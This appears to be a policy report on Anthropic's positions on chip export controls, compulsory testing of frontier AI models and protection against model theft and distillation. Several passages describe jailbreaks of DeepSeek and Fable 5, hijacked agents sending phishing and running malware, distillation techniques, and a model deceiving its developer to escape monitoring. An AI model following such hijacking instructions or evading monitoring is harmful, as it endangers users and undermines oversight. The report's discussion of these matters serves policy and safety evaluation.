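| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the Diffusion Rule | Supported it, but wanted tighter limits |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration halts H20 sales to China | Had asked for this in March |
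| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Had wanted to strengthen the rule |
| July 2025 | The administration allows H20 sales again | Objected |
| December 2025 | Trump announces that China may buy the H200 | Had urged the Senate to resist this |
| January 15, 2026 | BIS begins to review H200 licences case by case | Opposed such sales |
| November 19, 2026 | BIS restricts Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad | Had asked for this |
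| December 3, 2026 | Three export bills clear their last hurdle before joining the annual defense bill | Amodei backs one of them, OVERWATCH |

The requests about smaller orders and foreign agreements both built on the Diffusion Rule, which never took effect in practice. Companies generally had until May 15, 2025 to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests against the Diffusion Rule from industry and partner governments. BIS promised a replacement but took eighteen months to produce one.

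The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), formally repealed the old one, which BIS said had "never been enforced". The repeal removed the export category for model weights, although Anthropic had asked for controls on certain weights.

### From the H20 to the H200

The administration halted H20 sales about a month after Anthropic's submission. It reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In October 2025, Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in South Korea. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that Trump said the two had discussed China's purchases of American chips, but not Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced line.

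Anthropic made its case to the Senate on December 2 in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). Chhabra, the company's head of national security, praised the administration for keeping Blackwell chips from China and urged it not to allow chips close to them in performance, such as the H200. He predicted that if AI kept improving at its current rate, weaker chip controls would come to look as foolish as letting China into the World Trade Organization. He also said the Biden administration had acted too slowly and too weakly to extend America's lead.

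Later that month Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the conditions on January 15:

- **Performance:** The chip must already be on sale in the United States and stay below set limits on processing power and memory speed. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify.
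- **Supply:** Exports must not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need.
- **Volume:** China and Macau together may receive at most half as many units of a product as American customers have received.
- **Testing:** An independent laboratory in the United States must check the chips before they leave.
- **Users:** The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

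BIS wanted these conditions to keep China's computing power from overtaking America's. The volume limit still allowed large exports. If American customers had received two million H200s, for example, a million could go to China. However, officials could refuse a licence even when an applicant met the conditions.

The more lenient review covered only chips shipped from the United States to China or Macau. A Chinese company that wanted the same chips for a data center in Malaysia could still expect a refusal. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that sending the chips through the United States let the government collect its 25% as a tariff.

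Amodei responded in *The Adolescence of Technology*, eleven days after the rule came out. Defenders of chip sales said that spreading American technology around the world helped America win. He compared this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings. The comparison depends on his forecast about powerful AI. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which is dangerous immediately, an AI chip mostly does ordinary commercial work, and it becomes comparable to a weapon only if powerful AI arrives while the chip is still useful.

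### How many H200s reached China?

Fewer H200s went to China than Anthropic had reason to fear. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). Sales then increased. On November 17 Nvidia reported that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China but had stopped shipping them (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

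$2.4 billion buys roughly 70,000 H200s if each costs about as much as an H100 did at its release ($34,000). McGuire had considered sales of three million chips when warning about the H200 decision.

Official caution may not explain the small number. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Nvidia itself stopped the shipments, although it still had American approval. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, adds that the company left Chinese data centers out of its revenue forecast.

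The January rule remains in force, so H200 sales could resume if Nvidia wanted to make them and BIS approved them.

### Smuggling

Chinese companies have probably obtained far more chips illegally than through licences. Anthropic's paper *2028* cites federal charges against a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, and two other people for diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. That is slightly more than the licensed sales Nvidia reported in November. The paper also cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on chips that American companies may not sell to China.

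*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total have ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, that is between 750,000 and one million chips. In January 2025 Amodei thought a million chips would be hard to smuggle. If the estimate is right, smugglers have come close to that number, and many more chips have got past the controls than he expected.

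Part of the evidence comes from public trade statistics. When a server made in Taiwan travels to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, but China records an import from Taiwan. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China. Some of this trade is legal, because the same customs category includes ordinary servers. But the average price of servers from Malaysia and Indonesia was $350,000 to $450,000, and Nanos and his co-authors think that only AI servers cost that much. They estimate that the trade visible in these statistics was worth $11 billion or more in 2026.

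These figures are good evidence that AI servers reach China through Southeast Asia, but weaker evidence for the total of 1.5 gigawatts, which also relies on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. The firm believes even more chips travel through the United States. If so, agreements like those Anthropic proposed with foreign governments would miss the largest route, and money for American enforcement would matter more.

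### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use chips without bringing them into China by renting time on them in a foreign data center, sending its data there and downloading the finished model. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, train their best models this way in Southeast Asia. Until November 2026 this was mostly legal, because the controls covered chip sales but not remote access.

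The law was stricter when the Chinese company bought the chips itself. In guidance issued on May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they needed a licence to supply any company headquartered in China, even if its data center was in another country. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* traces this requirement to November 2023. Chinese companies could avoid it by renting chips abroad from a local firm that owned them. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore suspected of selling such access.

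Chhabra had asked the Senate to close this gap, and BIS mostly did so on November 19, 2026. The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data center worldwide that gives a "significant" amount of computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS set the threshold at 12 million points of total processing performance, a standard measure of computing power. That equals roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 points each, which is less than half the 1,700 chips that Anthropic considered too many for one order without review.

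Data centers that already rent out more than this to Chinese customers must get a licence by mid-February 2027 or risk losing access to American chips. A data center also needs a licence if it bought its chips for other customers and later rents them to Chinese ones.

The rule also targets smuggling routes by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer belongs to an American company and the exporter reports the sale. BIS threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter export rules on countries that tolerate evasion. These measures have the same purpose as Anthropic's proposed agreements, but rely on licences and threats instead of negotiated promises. In these five countries, the licence requirement is also much stricter than a lower limit on unreviewed orders would have been.

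Several gaps remain:

- **Recommendation systems:** Chinese online shops and social media companies may still rent chips to recommend products and videos. The same companies often develop frontier models, and someone would have to check what they actually run.
- **Scattered chips:** BIS adds up the computing power of data centers only if they are linked. A company could rent a few hundred chips in each of many separate places. That would be of little use for training a frontier model, which requires closely connected chips, but could be enough to serve customers.
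- **American data centers:** Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, according to Nanos and colleagues.

The rule immediately affected business. Nanos and his co-authors cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips.

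Anthropic probably deserves only part of the credit for the rule. Morrison Foerster links its timing to worldwide attention to smuggling and to the expectation that Congress would soon investigate. BIS does not seem to have led the work, since BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule.

### Chipmaking equipment

Chhabra told the Senate that chipmaking equipment gives the United States its most durable advantage. China can smuggle or stockpile finished chips, but they become outdated. With a full set of these machines, it could produce new chips for years, and the machines are extremely hard to copy.

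China cannot legally buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, but Anthropic sees several gaps in the controls on other equipment. Chinese companies stockpiled machines while the Biden administration was negotiating with its allies. Allied rules are weaker than American ones, so a Chinese factory may be able to buy from one country a tool that another refuses to sell. Some restrictions apply only to certain factories, and a machine sold to one factory may help another.

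Anthropic therefore wants more bans that cover all of China, and allied controls as strict as the American ones. It also wants to cut off spare parts and maintenance, which would affect machines that China already owns. Chhabra added that American chip factories should not use Chinese tools, because using them gives Chinese toolmakers useful information and a better reputation.

The November rule covers a related problem, in which a company from a restricted country designs a chip and has it made in a third country. Factories must already presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless evidence shows otherwise. BIS gave these designers fewer ways to overcome that presumption. It left the larger gaps in equipment controls to Congress or later rules.

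### The OVERWATCH and MATCH bills

Amodei endorsed the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act in June 2026. The OVERWATCH Act, championed by the Republican senator Jim Banks, would stop American companies from selling chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would further restrict sales to China of chipmaking equipment, including machines from ASML.

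OVERWATCH would mostly turn existing policy into law, since the administration already keeps Blackwell chips from China. That matters because Trump could otherwise allow Blackwell sales as suddenly as he allowed H200 sales. But the H200 is a generation older, so a ban on Blackwell-class chips would not by itself reverse the decision to allow H200 sales, which Anthropic had opposed most strongly. MATCH would change more, because it covers equipment that Chinese factories can still buy.

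Supporters hoped to pass the bills by attaching them to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, this effort involved three measures aimed at China (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By October, the House had passed its version of the defense bill and a Senate committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

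On December 3 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export bills, including OVERWATCH, to the defense bill. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. Congress still has to pass the final defense bill, and the president has to sign it. But IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on December 8 that Congress might not deal with MATCH, the equipment bill, until next year.

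### The case for selling chips to China

Huang has argued against the controls for years. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". Some officials agree, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said on CNBC in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology.

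Their argument is about software as much as chips. Developers write programs for Nvidia's chips, which makes it expensive to switch to another company's. If Chinese developers have to use Huawei's chips instead, Huawei's software will improve. Huawei would then have a mature product to sell in the rest of the world, perhaps at a subsidized price. The US attempt to slow China's AI would have created a strong competitor to the American chip industry.

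Sales also fund research on the next generation of chips and give Washington leverage, since it can punish China by cutting off chips only if China depends on them. Supporters of the H200 decision can add that the chip is a generation old and that the volume limit holds China to half of what American customers receive. On this view, China would get enough American chips to remain a customer but too few to overtake the United States.

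Strict rules could also drive away countries other than China. A Brazilian or Malaysian company that has to wait for an American licence may buy from Huawei instead, whose chips are worse but come without that delay. BIS says it wants the world to adopt American technology, but its new licence requirements make this harder.

### Anthropic's reply and its interests

Chhabra answers that the CCP will not allow China to remain dependent, and that Beijing will buy American chips only until it can replace them. He describes its policy of "dual circulation" as an attempt to make China independent of foreign suppliers while other countries come to depend on China. Anthropic also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said that access to restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect and dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's push for self-sufficiency.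 If the executive is right, selling chips to China would help Chinese AI now without weakening Huawei later.

Anthropic also argues that sales to China could help Huawei in other countries. Huawei can make only a limited number of chips, so if Chinese companies can buy from Nvidia, Huawei will have more left to export and could use them to fill data centers in poorer countries. The argument is a good reply to the claim that sales spread American technology, but it assumes that foreign customers want Huawei's chips and that Beijing would let Huawei export them during a shortage at home.

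Huang's argument, like Ding's warning about Chinese chipmaking, is stronger the later powerful AI arrives. His point about leverage is weaker, because China can keep using the chips it has already bought even if Washington cuts off sales.

Both companies also have money at stake. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China. Anthropic buys large numbers of chips, so it benefits if fewer go to Chinese buyers during a shortage. It also benefits when controls hold back its Chinese competitors.

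Anthropic has given up some business of its own. In September 2025 it banned companies majority-owned by Chinese firms from using Claude anywhere in the world, and Chhabra said this put national security ahead of near-term profit. He said that, to Anthropic's knowledge, no other frontier AI company had gone as far. But he also asked Congress and the administration to consider similar restrictions for the whole industry, which would stop Anthropic's American rivals from taking on the customers it had turned away.

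## What government testing of AI models does Anthropic want?

Anthropic wants Congress to make the developers of the most capable AI models test them for catastrophic risks, have outsiders check the results, and give an agency some way to stop the release of any model that fails. In March 2025 it wanted the government to learn how to test models. It then supported state laws that make companies disclose their own tests, and in June 2026 it proposed binding rules. Federal testing was still voluntary in early December 2026, but the government had used export rules that June to take two leading American models, both Anthropic's, offline for 18 days.

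### Capacity first, then disclosure

In March 2025, Anthropic asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, have NIST develop national security tests, and give federal testers classified computing facilities and a team that understood both AI and national security. Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become better at helping with some aspects of biological weapons development. DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, answered most of Anthropic's questions about making such weapons, even when the wording made the malicious purpose plain. Anthropic did not consider R1 itself a national security threat, but it wanted the government to be able to check quickly whether the next freely available model was one.

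Amodei later explained why the company had not asked for binding rules sooner. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have created useless paperwork and missed the real risks. Disclosure would produce the evidence for a better law. Anthropic therefore backed three state laws, whose main duties appear in The Paypers' "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026):

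- **California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers.
- **New York's RAISE Act**, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.
- **Illinois's SB 315** also takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first state law to require annual independent audits, beginning in 2028.

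California's legislators softened SB 53 to win over opponents. According to the California State Assembly, they dropped the independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic endorsed the bill but wanted developers to give more detail about their tests, and warned that the bill's compute threshold might miss some powerful models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* similarly finds that, across the states, the strictest bills failed while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. These modest laws mostly stop companies from dropping precautions they already take.

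### What Mythos Preview changed

Amodei moved from calling for disclosure to calling for binding rules mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview. He wrote that the cyber risks it revealed could disrupt banks, critical infrastructure and national security, and that it proved AI models were now strategically important tools.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) indicates how good Mythos Preview was at hacking. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs inside Google's Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can, and scores points for each level of control it gains. Mythos Preview earned 57% of the points, against 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38% for Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8. But GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview on a second set of hacking puzzles. At least two companies therefore had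 models with advanced hacking skills, and Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview only to selected partners did not bind its rivals.

This is strong evidence for rules on cyber risk but weaker evidence for rules on the other dangers Amodei wants to cover, since he wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own may not be far behind. He also left room for stricter rules if AI comes to look less like airplanes and more like material for nuclear weapons.

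### The June 2026 framework

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which Amodei called a legislative proposal, is 19 pages of recommendations that legislators would have to turn into law.

The obligations would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations), a tenth of California's threshold, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

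Developers would publish a summary of the results. They would also publish a risk report estimating how much danger remains after their safeguards, at least every six months. They would have 15 days to tell the government about a serious incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

An independent evaluator would then check the company's conclusions. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, get access to the most capable models, question the company and publish a review. It would have to protect trade secrets but could otherwise criticize the company freely. Anthropic concedes that independent evaluation is still immature, although it has since given METR staff employee-like access. It also worries that companies would choose lenient evaluators, so it suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign highly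 rated ones at random, especially when the stakes are high. Eventually a government agency could do the evaluations itself.

Anthropic also wants Congress to override state laws only if it passes federal rules at least as strong as the framework's strictest measures, and only on the specific matters those rules cover. Under this proposal, a company that obeyed the federal rules could still be sued under state law.

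### The power to block a model

The framework is least definite about blocking. Anthropic offers a range of options and says that lawmakers could start with the lighter ones. In the main option, an agency could act if it found one of four violations:

1. The developer did not complete and publish the required reports or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
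4. The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then fine the developer or forbid it to release further models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict a model that people were already using.

To prevent abuse, lawmakers could make the agency go to court for these remedies. In an emergency it could act first, but the measure would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Lawmakers could also forbid the agency to act on its own opinion of a model's risk, require it to treat equally capable models alike, and give developers a fast appeal.

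These powers are weaker than those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Amodei uses as a comparison. A new type of airliner needs the FAA's approval before it carries passengers. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer would not need approval for each release. Evaluators would review the developer's risk reports at intervals, so a dangerous model might already be in use when the agency stepped in.

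OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American policy institute, sees the power to block a model's release as the sharpest difference between the two proposals, because the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not do so.

### What a government test finds

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek is an example of such testing. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that testers compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When they made openly malicious requests using a common "jailbreak", a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. AI agents built on the same DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American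 models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their work. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

The 94% figure shows that DeepSeek's safeguards were easy to get around, but it doesn't measure how much harm the answers could do. A model may comply and still give an attacker nothing useful. So when CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in July 2026, it also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained.

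That test also showed that refusals depend heavily on how a request is worded. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even under a jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks without an openly malicious purpose. A single compliance rate would have hidden this difference. Anyone who runs their own copy of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so the results understate how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

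CAISI could be biased toward American models because it is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick responded to the DeepSeek results by saying "American AI dominates". But bias alone is unlikely to explain a gap between 94% and 8%, and other laboratories can run similar tests on DeepSeek's models because their weights are public.

The GLM-5.2 results also show a limit of any American power to block models. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, and CAISI judged its hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released only four months earlier. Blocking an American model might therefore delay public access to a dangerous skill by only a few months. Anthropic partly allows for this in the second half of its framework, which is about making society harder to attack, whoever builds the AI. Anthropic wants companies that make synthetic DNA to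 screen their orders, and governments to stockpile respirators for essential workers. It also wants the national cybersecurity agency to be able to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws as it does now.

### Washington's voluntary system

The government kept the testing body, as Anthropic had asked in 2025, but left it weak. Lutnick took "safety" out of its name that June and, MeriTalk reported, complained that national security had long been used as a cover for regulation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the body had $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, had no permanent head, and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that its leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It had also been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing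 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that Trump had ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), created a separate testing process. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026), and some industry officials wanted only 14.

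Anthropic worked with officials as they developed this approach, and Amodei welcomed the order as a step forward. But the order covers only one of his four risks and is explicitly not a basis for compulsory licensing. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may not learn why its model received the designation. The administration finished the details of the voluntary system in August. They were still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

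Congress moved slowly toward Anthropic's position. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, that would require disclosure, a form of outside audit and protection for whistleblowers. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that in July the draft's sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced one part of it as a separate bill covering audits and transparency reports. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is stricter than Anthropic's framework on at least one point, because it treats any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whereas Anthropic would count only cases that cause death or injury.

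Anthropic has not fully cooperated with government testers. Kelly (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. This shows how little a voluntary system can guarantee, though it doesn't contradict a request for American legislation.

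### The 18-day shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would comply by turning the models off for everyone, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

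The order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recounts that Amazon's chief executive passed the findings to the Treasury secretary. According to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Lutnick gave a different reason in his letter, warning that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might obtain the models.

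Anthropic says the danger was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, and anyone could use some of them to check the result. Neither the government nor Amazon has published comparable evidence. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the administration blamed Anthropic's conduct for the controls.

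The legal basis was doubtful. The letter used a procedure in the export rules that lets BIS tell a single company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence. It cited a regulation about military intelligence users and a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two main problems:

- **Who the order covered:** The regulation applies to users from a limited set of countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners from everywhere.
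- **What counts as an export:** Inside the United States, the rules treat "releasing" technology to a foreigner as an export. Fable's users see only its answers, never its weights or code, and BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The government could reply that foreigners can copy a model by distillation, a danger Anthropic often warns about. But the rules on releases to foreigners do not cover the compiled version of ordinary software, even though people can reverse-engineer it. An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23.

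The government let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. Reddie (2026) quotes Lutnick's finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for them. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls this a fragile truce. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and computing power for tests.

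### Would the rules favor large companies?

David Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture could also apply to compulsory testing. Evaluations and reports cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. Anthropic already produces most of the documents its framework would require, so it would have less to change than a rival that had never written a risk report.

The cost of an evaluator is a weak objection because the rules would apply only to developers that earn at least $500 million a year from AI or spend at least $1 billion on research. Companies of that size can afford one. The rules would cover Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but not most startups.

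The exemption creates a different problem, because a small company's model can be dangerous too. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take less than 10^25 in a little over two years, and an exempt company could build it. Anthropic acknowledges that lawmakers may later need a threshold based on what a model can do. But someone would then have to test small companies' models to find out whether the rules applied, which would bring back the burden that the present thresholds avoid.

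### Could a government abuse the power?

Both sides of this argument can cite the June shutdown as their best example. Opponents of a blocking power can say that an administration that stretched the export rules would also stretch a law written to grant that power. The shutdown order came three months after the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over limits on the use of its models, so there was an obvious reason to suspect retaliation.

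Rasser draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that the government can already shut down a model in practice but has no trusted way to decide when it should. One company's untested claims about another's product led to a worldwide shutdown, which is what people fear from a captured regulator. He wants Congress to create a review agency with its own emergency powers and protections against capture. He does not think the agency should take Anthropic's technical claims on trust either. Anthropic also still supports a blocking power. It objected that the June order did not come from a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

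The safeguards in Anthropic's proposed law would have made the June order much harder to issue. A competitor's report of a jailbreak is not one of the four violations, and the agency would have needed a judge's support to keep the models offline. The same safeguards could be dangerous if an evaluator overlooked a serious risk, because the agency could not act on its own judgment.

A new law would also do little good if officials could bypass it. Anthropic's framework would leave in place the export powers that Commerce used in June. Unless Congress or the courts decide that using a model over the internet is not an export, a future administration could ignore the testing agency and send another letter.

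## How should states help stop the theft and copying of models?

Anthropic wants the US government to help AI companies protect their model weights from spies, and to punish foreign companies that copy American models through distillation. Stolen weights would do more damage, but most of the public dispute is about distillation. In 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese companies of it and told American developers how those companies operate. Distillation has probably helped Chinese laboratories stay close behind American ones, though there is no good public measure of how much.

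### What a thief would gain

A Chinese company that stole a frontier model's weights would get around the limits that chip controls put on training. It would still need chips to run the model, and the owner might have a better model within months. But if the stolen model could do AI research, it could help the thief build the next one, so theft becomes more dangerous as models get closer to powerful AI.

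Export controls on chips also give rivals a reason to steal models. Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that individual AI systems were already worth billions of dollars and were doubly attractive targets because they were built with computing power that some countries could not buy.

Insiders can also steal AI secrets. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

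### The security requests of March 2025

Anthropic asked the Trump administration for help in six areas:

- **Intelligence:** Laboratories and intelligence agencies would warn each other about hacking attempts and malicious uses of models, through both classified and unclassified channels. The agencies would also make foreign AI development a top priority, and would monitor it together with the laboratories and America's closest intelligence allies.
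- **Clearances:** The government would process security clearances for laboratory staff faster. Without a clearance, an employee cannot read a classified warning about an attack on their own company.
- **Data centers:** NIST would write new standards for the cyber and physical security of the computers that train and run AI models.
- **Confidential computing:** Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing decrypts them only inside a sealed-off part of the hardware, so that even someone who controls the rest of the machine cannot read them. NIST would write technical standards for this too.
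- **Purchasing:** The government would require better security for the AI systems it buys, which would give developers a commercial reason to improve.
- **Agents:** The Energy Department and the director of national intelligence would study what extra security might be necessary for models that act largely on their own.

Intelligence sharing has had the most visible results. In April 2026, OSTP told federal agencies to give American developers information about foreign distillation, and in September three agencies published a detailed description of the methods. The Action Plan's standards for high-security data centers were for military and intelligence use, whereas Anthropic had asked for standards that also covered commercial ones.

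In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum that directs the military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from foreign theft, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. The memorandum replaced the Biden administration's one on AI and national security, which Anthropic had wanted to keep.

None of the March 2025 requests would have forced a laboratory to protect its weights. Security rules for government purchases affect only companies that want to sell to the government. If one theft can damage the whole system of export controls, as Anthropic argues, this is a weakness, because the least careful laboratory puts everyone's lead at risk.

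### How distillation works

A developer needs only an ordinary customer account to distill a model. The developer asks the strong "teacher" model many questions and trains the weaker "student" on its answers.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a small example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 training examples, in two languages, to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer explained that this appeals to companies short of chips because they pay for an expensive answer once and can use it in training repeatedly.

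Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more elaborate methods. A teacher model can generate tens of thousands of practice tasks for reinforcement learning and grade the student model's attempts. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produced examples of reasoning for another model to imitate.

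Distillation saves computing power but still requires some. Anthropic says that large-scale distillation takes advanced chips, so the chip controls limit copying too. The copy is also usually weaker than the original. According to Asia Times, the OSTP memo that condemned distillation acknowledged that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

### Anthropic's accusations

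Anthropic accused three Chinese companies in February 2026 and a fourth in June.

| Company | Date of accusation | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | (see above) |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million | (see above) |
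| Alibaba | June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |

Anthropic made its accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two senators. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports that Anthropic said the campaign took place between April 22 and June 5 and blamed operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory. Anthropic called it "the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic to date", according to Quartz (2026).

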